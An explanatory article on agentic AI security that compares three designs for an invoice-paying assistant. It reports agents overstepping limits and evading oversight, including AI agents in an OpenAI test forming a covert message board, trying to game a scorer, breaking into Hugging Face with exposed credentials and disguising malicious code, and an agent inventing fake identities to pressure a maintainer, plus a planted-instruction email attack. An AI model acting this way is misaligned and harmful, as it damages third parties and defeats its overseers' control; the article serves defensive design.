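A tool that an agent uses can also become malicious. Researchers found that the publisher of postmark-mcp, an MCP server, released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. Any agent connected to the server was at risk, whether it worked alone or with other agents.

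The most elaborate of these cases comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what new models could do in the hands of an attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 that was supposed to solve a security challenge on a simulated network in July 2026. The agent had access to the open internet and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. One agent had written all the messages, although they appeared to come from several people who agreed with each other.

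### One package in many frameworks

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 affected many agent systems at once, but it didn't depend on messages between agents. LiteLLM is a software package that connects programs to language models. CrewAI, DSPy, Microsoft GraphRAG and dozens of other frameworks for building agents rely on it.

According to Help Net Security, the attacker was itself a program, called hackerbot-claw, that needed no human direction after its launch. It obtained the credential that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions, and published two versions with a hidden backdoor. In the three hours they were available, people and automated systems downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times. Probably far fewer organisations were affected, because a company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

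Both versions of the invoice assistant would have been exposed if they had used LiteLLM. In version A, the backdoor would have run beside the one agent that holds all three tools. In version B, it would have run beside all four agents, so an attacker could have collected the credentials for all three tools from separate programs. Splitting the tools between agents protects the company when one agent reads a hostile email, but not when every agent contains the same hostile code.

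The number of agents therefore made little difference here. The speed of updates mattered a lot, because a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both compromised ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

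Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents could communicate because they all installed software from the same internal package store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there, and other agents found it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first, and that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two employees of METR, a research organisation, and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

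Most of this traffic was about how to get a passing score on tasks the agents couldn't solve. Some agents suspected that data stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, would show how the scoring program worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them for the others. The next day, agents got into the company's internal systems, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

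Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

### What the group added

METR concludes that the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The comparison below separates these milestones from the steps that one agent might have managed.

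| What happened | Who did it | Could one agent have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding exposed credentials | One agent, after another had suggested looking for some | Probably |
| Getting the first internal data from Hugging Face | The same agent | Probably |
| Learning what happens after an agent submits its task | Agents that arranged for information to reach the others after they had stopped | No, because a lone agent's run ends at that point |
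| Trying experiments that could ruin an agent's own task | Volunteers, some of them under pressure from other agents | Hardly, because it would have lost the chance to use the result |
| Continuing research beyond one agent's budget | An agent with a larger budget, which received the first agent's notes | Only with a larger budget of its own |
| Exploring many parts of Hugging Face's systems at once | Hundreds of agents | Only one after another |

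The last column is partly judgement, but other incidents support the first two answers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta accidentally gave one of its models internet access during a test, and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps into Hugging Face's systems to one instance of its research model. So a single agent could probably have broken in somewhere, but more slowly and with less reach.

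The group also organised itself. The agent with the larger budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents agreed on terms for claiming a job, vetoing an action or asking others to stop. OpenAI had launched separate agents, but within two days some were working in something close to the hybrid arrangement that Kim and colleagues describe, with orchestrators and direct messages between workers.

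It is less clear whether this coordination helped the agents. They never found a general way to fool the scoring program in the period METR examined, and METR finds it hard to tell how much of their cooperation advanced that aim and how much distracted from it. There was no comparison group of equally capable agents without a message board.

The picture of a well-organised group also comes partly from AI analysis. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. One transcript agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The agent analysing this case did not make clear that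 it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Two checkers using the same model had excused the same behaviour in similar ways.

### A mistake that most of the group shared

The agents didn't need to break into Hugging Face to get full marks. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they assumed the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have submitted the answer and passed.

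Most of the later work, including the break-in, resulted from this mistake. The assumption came from a research paper about ExploitGym, and the notes that the first agent passed to the future coordinator repeated it. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they expected the scoring program to treat anyone who had seen the answers as a cheat. The warnings made agents less likely to simply submit the answer.

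This resembles the cascades in ASI08, but messages are only part of the explanation. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and several could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper without any contact. A check by a different model might have caught the error. Asking OpenAI's staff would have settled it, but the agents had no legitimate way to do that.

The attack itself spread faster. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read internal files, and more than 90% eventually joined. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to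 collaborate in certain settings.

Signatures would not have prevented any of this, because the messages that drove the attack came from real participants. The agents did choose their own names, and nothing verified who had written a message, which is one of the weaknesses in ASI07.

### Copies that share a place to write

OpenAI had designed many single agents with no links between them. They became a multi-agent system because each could read what the others wrote to the package store. The 1,200 agents on the message board had 1,438,800 one-way routes between them, by the formula for a shared folder, n(n − 1).

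The channel developed over two months. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open some files for a spreadsheet task accidentally left one of its own files in the store. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day. The agents wrote the notes using the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't have to break into anything.

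An internal OpenAI team saw message board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store made it crash. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and removed the shared login from new work. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the communication between agents was.

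Erasing the board didn't remove the behaviour, because OpenAI's training had reinforced it. The company gives its models a tool for working with other agents and rewards them for using it well, and it believes the models generalised from this to improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, increased sharply.

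Agents can also share a place that belongs to someone else. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI had given all of these agents internet access but had not connected them to each other.

Agents can use what earlier agents left behind, even long after those agents and their model have stopped running. On 19 July, agents running yet another of OpenAI's internal models found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

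The invoice company would create a similar channel if it ran ten copies of version A at the end of the month and let them add comments to orders. One copy might read the thief's email and write under order 1183 that the supplier has changed banks. The copy that processes the supplier's next invoice could then find that comment in the company's own records, where it looks more reliable than an email. Although the company thinks of the ten copies as separate single agents, there are 90 one-way routes between them.

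To keep the copies separate, the company has to look for every place where one copy can leave text that another may read. These could include comment fields, draft emails, temporary files and the reference lines of past payments. It can make most of them read-only or clear them after each invoice. Giving each copy its own login would also show which one wrote a suspicious comment, whereas the agents in OpenAI's tests shared a login.

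The company's agents are much less likely to organise an attack than those in OpenAI's tests, which combined impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model, long running times and reduced safeguards. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This result is preliminary and covers only break-ins. Such safeguards are unlikely to stop a copy of the model from leaving a misleading comment in a field it is allowed to use, because doing so breaks no rule.

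### What OWASP's incident evidence counts

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* is the broadest attempt to collect such cases. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists known software flaws, suppliers' warnings and reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk. The new edition also comes with a live tracker of incidents and attack methods, according to *AMA Webinar*, an announcement by the security company Zenity.

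Nearly every category has some evidence, but the amount may differ between them. Help Net Security gives totals for software projects, not for OWASP's ten categories, so they can't show how many confirmed incidents belong under ASI07 or ASI08. The individual cases it describes involve compromised packages, malicious or faulty tools, and coding agents that escaped their restrictions or made mistakes, and none involves a forged message between two agents.

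| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

An advisory is a public warning about a flaw, which someone may have found before any attacker used it. Projects that publish their code, attract many researchers or fix flaws openly tend to have more advisories. A project's name also doesn't show which design a system uses, since a developer can use n8n, which connects software services into workflows, to build one agent, several or none.

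OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten risk categories. That figure counts the kinds of risk planted text can contribute to, and doesn't mean that 60% of incidents begin with it. The finding helps explain why so many cases need only one agent. An agent that reads a hostile document and has a dangerous tool can do harm immediately, while forging a message between agents requires a second agent and access to the channel between them.

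### The missing denominators

Even a complete list of incidents would not show which design fails more often. For that, one would need to know how many systems of each kind are in use and what share of their failures become public. The number of reported incidents for a design is roughly:

reported incidents = systems in use × failures per system × share reported

Let I be the number of reported incidents, N the number of systems and s the share of failures that people report, with the subscript 1 for single-agent designs and m for multi-agent designs. The failure rate of multi-agent systems relative to single agents is then:

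(Iₘ / I₁) × (N₁ / Nₘ) × (s₁ / sₘ)

Suppose, for illustration, that a list contains 90 incidents with single agents and 10 with several. The same list can support opposite conclusions:

| Share of systems that have one agent | Reporting of multi-agent failures, compared with single-agent ones | Failure rate of multi-agent systems (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Equally often | 0.44 |
| 80% | Half as often | 0.89 |
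| 95% | Equally often | 2.1 |
| 95% | Half as often | 4.2 |

Nobody publishes the values of N. The closest figures concern coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. Help Net Security also cites an analysis by the investment firm a16z that puts coding far ahead of every other business use. A coding assistant is typically one agent working for one developer, so single agents would probably dominate a list of incidents even if they were the safer design. But the OWASP figure doesn't show how widely each project is used, and one may have a thousand times as many users as another. Some coding tools also start subagents, so it is unclear whether they should count as single agents.

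Incidents are also more likely to become public if they happen at a large laboratory or harm another organisation. A small company whose agents pay the wrong supplier has little reason to announce it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such events systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

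Failures that spread between agents may also be harder to recognise. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the message board weeks before they understood what it was, even though they had records of every agent's work. A business that keeps only the final output might record a wrong payment as one agent's mistake when it began with another agent's message. But dramatic multi-agent failures attract unusual attention. People also haven't agreed on a unit for counting them, so the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700.

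AISI's figures are a rare example where the total number of runs is known. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. This happened in 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and 9 of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), which suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. The test was a difficult hacking task with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. AISI warns that these rates don't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

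A company could compare the two designs for its own assistant by giving both the same invoices, some with planted errors and attacks, and counting the wrong payments. If each design makes no wrong payments in 100 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the company would need many more trials to detect a difference between two fairly reliable designs.

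## Counting the risks in three designs for the same assistant

Until the company has run enough trials to compare wrong payments directly, it can compare the designs by counting the risks in each. Version A is still one agent with all three tools, and version B is still an orchestrator whose reader, checker and payer write to it in prose. Version C has two agents. The reader has only the mailbox tool and can return only the order number, the amount in cents and the bank account, each in a fixed field. The acting agent has the records and payment tools. It calls the reader as it would call a tool, compares the reply with the company's records and pays.

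### What each version exposes

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Links between agents | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool connections | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool credentials per agent | 3 | 1 each for the reader, checker and payer, none for the orchestrator | 1 for the reader, 2 for the acting agent |
| Contexts that combine untrusted text with payment power | 1 | None with the email itself, 1 with prose based on it | None (numbers only) |
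| Points where a check can stop an error | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Model queries per invoice | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Estimated tokens per invoice (A = 1) | 1 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The check points are the tool calls plus the messages between agents. Version B has the most, with nine, but six of those are prose messages, which usually require another language model to check. An ordinary program can check the reader's reply in version C because it consists of three numbers. The most useful check point is the call to the payment tool, which all three versions have.

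The credentials row makes version B look safer than it is, because an agent in effect also holds the permissions of any agent that obeys it. Let P(i) be the tools that agent i holds and E(i) everything it can cause to happen. Then:

E(i) = P(i) ∪ E(j) ∪ E(k) ∪ …

Here j, k and so on are the agents that act on i's messages without checking them. If the payer acts on the orchestrator's messages without checking them, and the orchestrator does the same with the reader's, then E(reader) includes the payment tool. In version C, the reader can influence a payment only through three numbers.

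OpenAI suggests a similar way to compare agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent can access, do or contact, and the effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In version A, that could be a payment of any size to any account. Version B has the same maximum if the orchestrator may overrule the checker, because the checker's decision is then not binding. Version C also has the same maximum until the company adds a rule to the payment tool.

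### Where the token estimates come from

Suppose each agent has 500 tokens of instructions, plus 200 for every tool or agent it can call. The order record takes 300 tokens, the payment confirmation 100, and every request, reply and tool call also 100. Each query includes everything already in that agent's context. If the email has e tokens, the totals per invoice are:

A: 6,100 + 3e  B: 12,100 + e  C: 8,300 + e

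Version A processes the email in three of its four queries, while the other versions process it once. With an email of 1,000 tokens, version B uses 1.4 times as many tokens as version A, and version C uses about the same number. If the email is longer than 3,000 tokens, as a long thread with earlier replies might be, version A uses the most. Many providers charge less for text that a model has processed in a previous query, which would reduce the cost of processing the email repeatedly.

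These totals don't include reasoning. If the models reason at length before each output, the total depends mainly on the number of queries, and the ratios approach 10/4 = 2.5 for version B and 6/4 = 1.5 for version C. Kim and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.1 for centralised teams, but their teams could go through several rounds on one task.

### A planted instruction

Suppose the thief's email about order 1183 is a request to send the €4,200 to a new account, which the finance department has supposedly approved. In the same email, the thief tells the assistant to list other suppliers' prices in the payment's reference line.

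In version A, the agent that reads this email can look up the prices and send them with the payment. Only its own judgement prevents that, although it can at least see that both requests come from the same email.

Stealing the prices is harder in version B because the reader has to repeat the request, the orchestrator has to ask the checker for the prices and pass them on, and the payer has to put them in the reference line. A refusal at any step stops the theft. The false account needs less cooperation, because the orchestrator only has to accept the reader's explanation for the mismatch.

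In version C, the request for prices stops at the reader, even if the reader is completely deceived, because the reply has no field for it. The false account number gets through without any mistake by the reader, whose job is to copy that number from the email. The acting agent then finds a different number in the company's records. It has no story about an approval to explain the difference, so it may be less likely than version B's orchestrator to excuse it. But it could still decide that the records are out of date and pay the thief.

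### The rule that catches a false account

A program between the agents and the bank can compare each payment with the company's own records, using the same comparison that catches altered orders. It pays only if the order is open and unpaid, the account is the one on file and the amount equals the agreed price. Checking the account number's format wouldn't help. European account numbers contain check digits that reveal most typing errors, but the thief has given a real account.

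The program should also write the reference line itself and be the only component with the bank credential, or a deceived agent could bypass it. No agent may change the account on file. With these restrictions, the rule stops both of the thief's requests in all three versions, as long as the records are correct. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, recommends confirming critical details of an agent's output against multiple sources, and the rule applies that general recommendation.

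An attack can now do much less damage, because a deceived agent can at worst pay genuine suppliers the agreed price too early. With 50 open orders of €4,200 each, those early payments could still total €210,000, so the program should allow only one payment per email. It can also require a record that the goods have arrived. Accounts departments already compare the order, delivery and invoice in this way, which they call a three-way match.

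With the rule in place, version A is nearly as safe as version C for this task, but a deceived agent in version A could still write a misleading report to the finance department. If the company later added a tool for sending emails, that agent could also send the records to the thief, while the acting agent in version C would still not have read the thief's text. The separation therefore becomes more valuable as the assistant gets more tools.

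### A misread amount

Now suppose the email is genuine, but the model misreads "4.200" on the invoice and records €42,000. In version A, the agent looks up the order and finds an agreed price of €4,200. The email is still in its context, so it can read the invoice again and correct the amount.

The checker in version B reports the same mismatch, because it uses the same records. The orchestrator can't look at the email, so it has to ask the reader again, which takes three more queries. Version C also needs a second request to the reader. Its fixed fields don't prevent the error, since 4200000 cents is as valid a number as 420000. If the agents in any version overlook the mismatch, the payment rule stops the transfer.

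The rule can't stop an error that leaves the amount equal to the agreed price. If the supplier mentions a credit that the invoice doesn't deduct, the amount still matches the agreed €4,200 and the payment goes through. Version A is the most likely to catch the credit because it keeps the whole email. In version C, the company can partly reduce the risk of missing it by adding a fourth field, where the reader answers yes or no to whether a person should look at the email. The program uses this field only to hold payments. A thief who makes the reader answer "no" gains nothing that the other three fields didn't already allow, and a "yes" would draw attention to the fraud.

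| Event | A | B | C | Payment rule, in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email asks for other suppliers' prices | Stops if the agent refuses | Stops if any agent along the way refuses | Stops at the reader | Stops |
| The email gives a false account | Stops if the agent trusts the records over the email | Stops if the orchestrator accepts the checker's objection | Stops if the acting agent trusts the records | Stops |
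| The model misreads the amount | Stops if the agent notices the mismatch | Stops if the orchestrator accepts the checker's objection | Stops if the acting agent notices the mismatch | Stops |
| The model overlooks a credit | Goes through | Goes through if the reader omits it | Goes through unless the reader asks for a person | Goes through |

### A decision procedure

The same reasoning gives a procedure for other assistants. Some of its steps have experimental support, while others rest mainly on judgement.

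1. **Measure one agent first.** Let it process old invoices in a test environment, including some with inserted errors and planted instructions, and count the wrong payments. Experiments support this starting point: in the comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, one agent usually did as well as a team on tasks whose steps depend on each other, and at lower cost.
2. **Add an agent only for a specific reason.** The work may split into parts that can proceed at the same time, the material may no longer fit in one context, or a permission boundary may be necessary. The finance benchmark gives good evidence for the first reason. The evidence for the second is weak, since Tran and Kiela tested artificially damaged contexts and not very long ones. Tests of CaMeL and of fixed-field messages support the third, but only when the messages between the two sides are restricted.
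3. **Give each new agent fewer permissions than the whole system has.** Count E(i), not only the agent's own tools. This is long-standing security practice, and its application to chains of agents is a matter of judgement.
4. **Use an ordinary program wherever the task needs no judgement.** This step rests mostly on logic, with some support from tests in which programs enforced policies on tool calls.
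5. **Remove an agent and test again.** Keep it only if the results get worse without it or if it enforces a boundary the system needs. This is judgement, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise developers to test agents with and without other agents present.

The last step takes more invoices than a company might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% at the usual significance level, the company needs about 430 invoices for each design. For rates of 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300 for each, or nearly a year's worth at 200 a month. Running both designs on the same past invoices reduces these numbers, because the company can then look only at the invoices for which the designs gave different results.

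For the invoice assistant, the procedure starts with version A. Separate copies can handle the parallel work, and one invoice easily fits in a context, so the permission boundary is the only reason to add an agent, which leads to version C.

The fourth step removes version C's acting agent, because a program can do its remaining job of looking up an order, comparing two numbers and making a payment. The program can also fetch the email, so the reader no longer needs a tool. This leaves one language model that turns an email into a few fields, and a program that does everything else. The model no longer chooses actions in a loop, so it isn't an agent. The design has no links between agents and no context with payment power. Under the assumptions above, it uses about 1,600 tokens for a 1,000-token email, roughly a sixth of version A's total.

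This design is less flexible than version A. Unusual invoices, such as one that covers two orders, would go to a person, whereas version A might have handled them itself. If 30 of the 200 monthly invoices are unusual and each takes ten minutes, they would take five hours a month. The company could have an agent prepare these cases for a person, as long as that agent can't make payments.

### Least agency

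OWASP recommends a similar restraint, which it calls least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security company, emphasises avoiding autonomy where it adds no value.

Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits what it may decide without asking. Version B follows least privilege better than version A because none of its agents has more than one tool. It follows least agency less well because four models interpret messages and choose actions for a task that one could do, and the orchestrator decides whether the checker's objections matter. A payment tool that accepts only an order number would satisfy both principles even in version A, since the agent could start a payment but couldn't choose the account or the amount.

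Sotiropoulos recommends narrowly limiting agents' tools and privileges, avoiding open-ended tools, and requiring approval for individual actions. These controls apply to one agent as well as to several. He also warns against trusting instructions from other agents, which rules out version B as originally described, because its payer obeys them.

### OWASP's adoption tiers and governance levels

In June 2026, OWASP added a decision tool to its report on the state of agent security. The tool compares the kind of agent an organisation uses with how well the organisation governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists six tiers of adoption. The right-hand column below applies them to invoices.

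| Tier | What it covers | A possible invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that employees adopt without approval | A clerk pastes invoices into a public chatbot |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a supplier's product | A built-in feature of the accounting software |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | A platform that answers questions about invoices |
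| AT3 | An agent built on a low-code or no-code platform that acts on real data | A clerk sets up an automatic approval flow |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | An agent that writes scripts to reconcile payments |
| AT5 | An agent that the company builds itself, with control over its identity, tools and limits | Version A |

The other axis has four levels. At level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents pose distinct risks. At level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner, logs and human involvement in high-impact decisions, but only periodic monitoring. At level 3, monitoring is continuous, staff can pause the agents with a kill switch, and software enforces the policies.

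For each workflow, a combination of tier and level is green if governance matches the deployment, yellow if security staff may lack full oversight, and red if governance is inadequate. "Don't operate in the red cells," Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leaders, told the audience at its launch. An organisation in a red cell can add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

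Infosecurity Magazine says the deployment axis continues past custom agents to multi-agent systems and then to federated systems, which span organisations. Versions B and C would be further along it than version A, and version B would be further still if a payment company ran the payer. More demanding governance makes sense for version B, whose staff must follow six messages per invoice as well as the tool calls. It is less obviously right for version C, whose second agent exists to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. A company that considers only the tier might reject version C for the wrong reason, so it should also consider permissions, as the second remedy implies.

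Level 2 would be a reasonable minimum for any version that makes payments, because an employee would have to approve new bank accounts. Fogel argues that periodic monitoring is too slow for agents that act at machine speed. At 20 payments an hour, a weekly review could come hundreds of payments too late, so the company would need an automatic limit even if it adopted nothing else from level 3.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

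CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Two of the invented scenarios in the guidance are close to versions A and B.

In the first case, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's excessive privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. In the second case, separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution approve an incorrect payment. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so staff struggle to identify which agent caused the error.

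The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that every component widens the attack surface. They also recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on handoffs, and suggest roles called orchestrator, reader and actuator. This advice would be contradictory only if risk depended solely on the number of components. Version B divides the functions but still allows one agent to pass a claim to the next in prose. Version C has a real boundary at its only handoff, so its extra component removes more risk than it adds.

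The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so the payment rule would be a better second check for the invoice assistant.

The agencies write that system designers, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action. In version C, the program should therefore hold every payment to an unfamiliar account, regardless of the acting agent's assessment. Approving all 200 monthly payments at five minutes each would take a person almost 17 hours. If four suppliers change banks in a month and each change requires a 15-minute phone call, approving only those changes would take one hour.

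The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and giving them more autonomy as the organisation learns how they behave. The company could begin by letting the assistant prepare payments for an employee to release. It could then allow automatic payments, up to a daily limit, to accounts on file, and return to manual release if errors increase.

### Where the advice conflicts

The clearest disagreement is over whether to build such an assistant at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers is neither, so on a strict reading none of the three versions should make payments on its own. OWASP's tool permits riskier uses if governance is strengthened to match. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Sotiropoulos argued at its launch that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability".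 He has a point if a ban would drive clerks to paste invoices into public chatbots (tier AT0). That is a reason to offer them an approved tool, but the tool doesn't need to be able to make payments.

They also differ on how new the controls need to be. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, while OWASP argues in its report that stronger versions of traditional controls won't be enough. Their positions are closer in practice, because the agencies also call for tests designed for agents. For the invoice assistant, the control that stops the most is an old one from accounting, but watching for unusual messages between agents would require a new one.

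Model developers have disagreed about how many agents to use since Anthropic and Cognition published opposing articles in 2025. OpenAI's maximum completed effect doesn't depend on the number of agents. If version B's payer can send any amount to any account when the orchestrator tells it to, adding a fifth agent to review the reader's reports doesn't change the maximum unless that agent can block the payment.

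The agencies also suggest that organizations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it. The company could ask suppliers to enter the order number and amount in a web form. The payment rule would work as before, and no language model would have to read the invoice.
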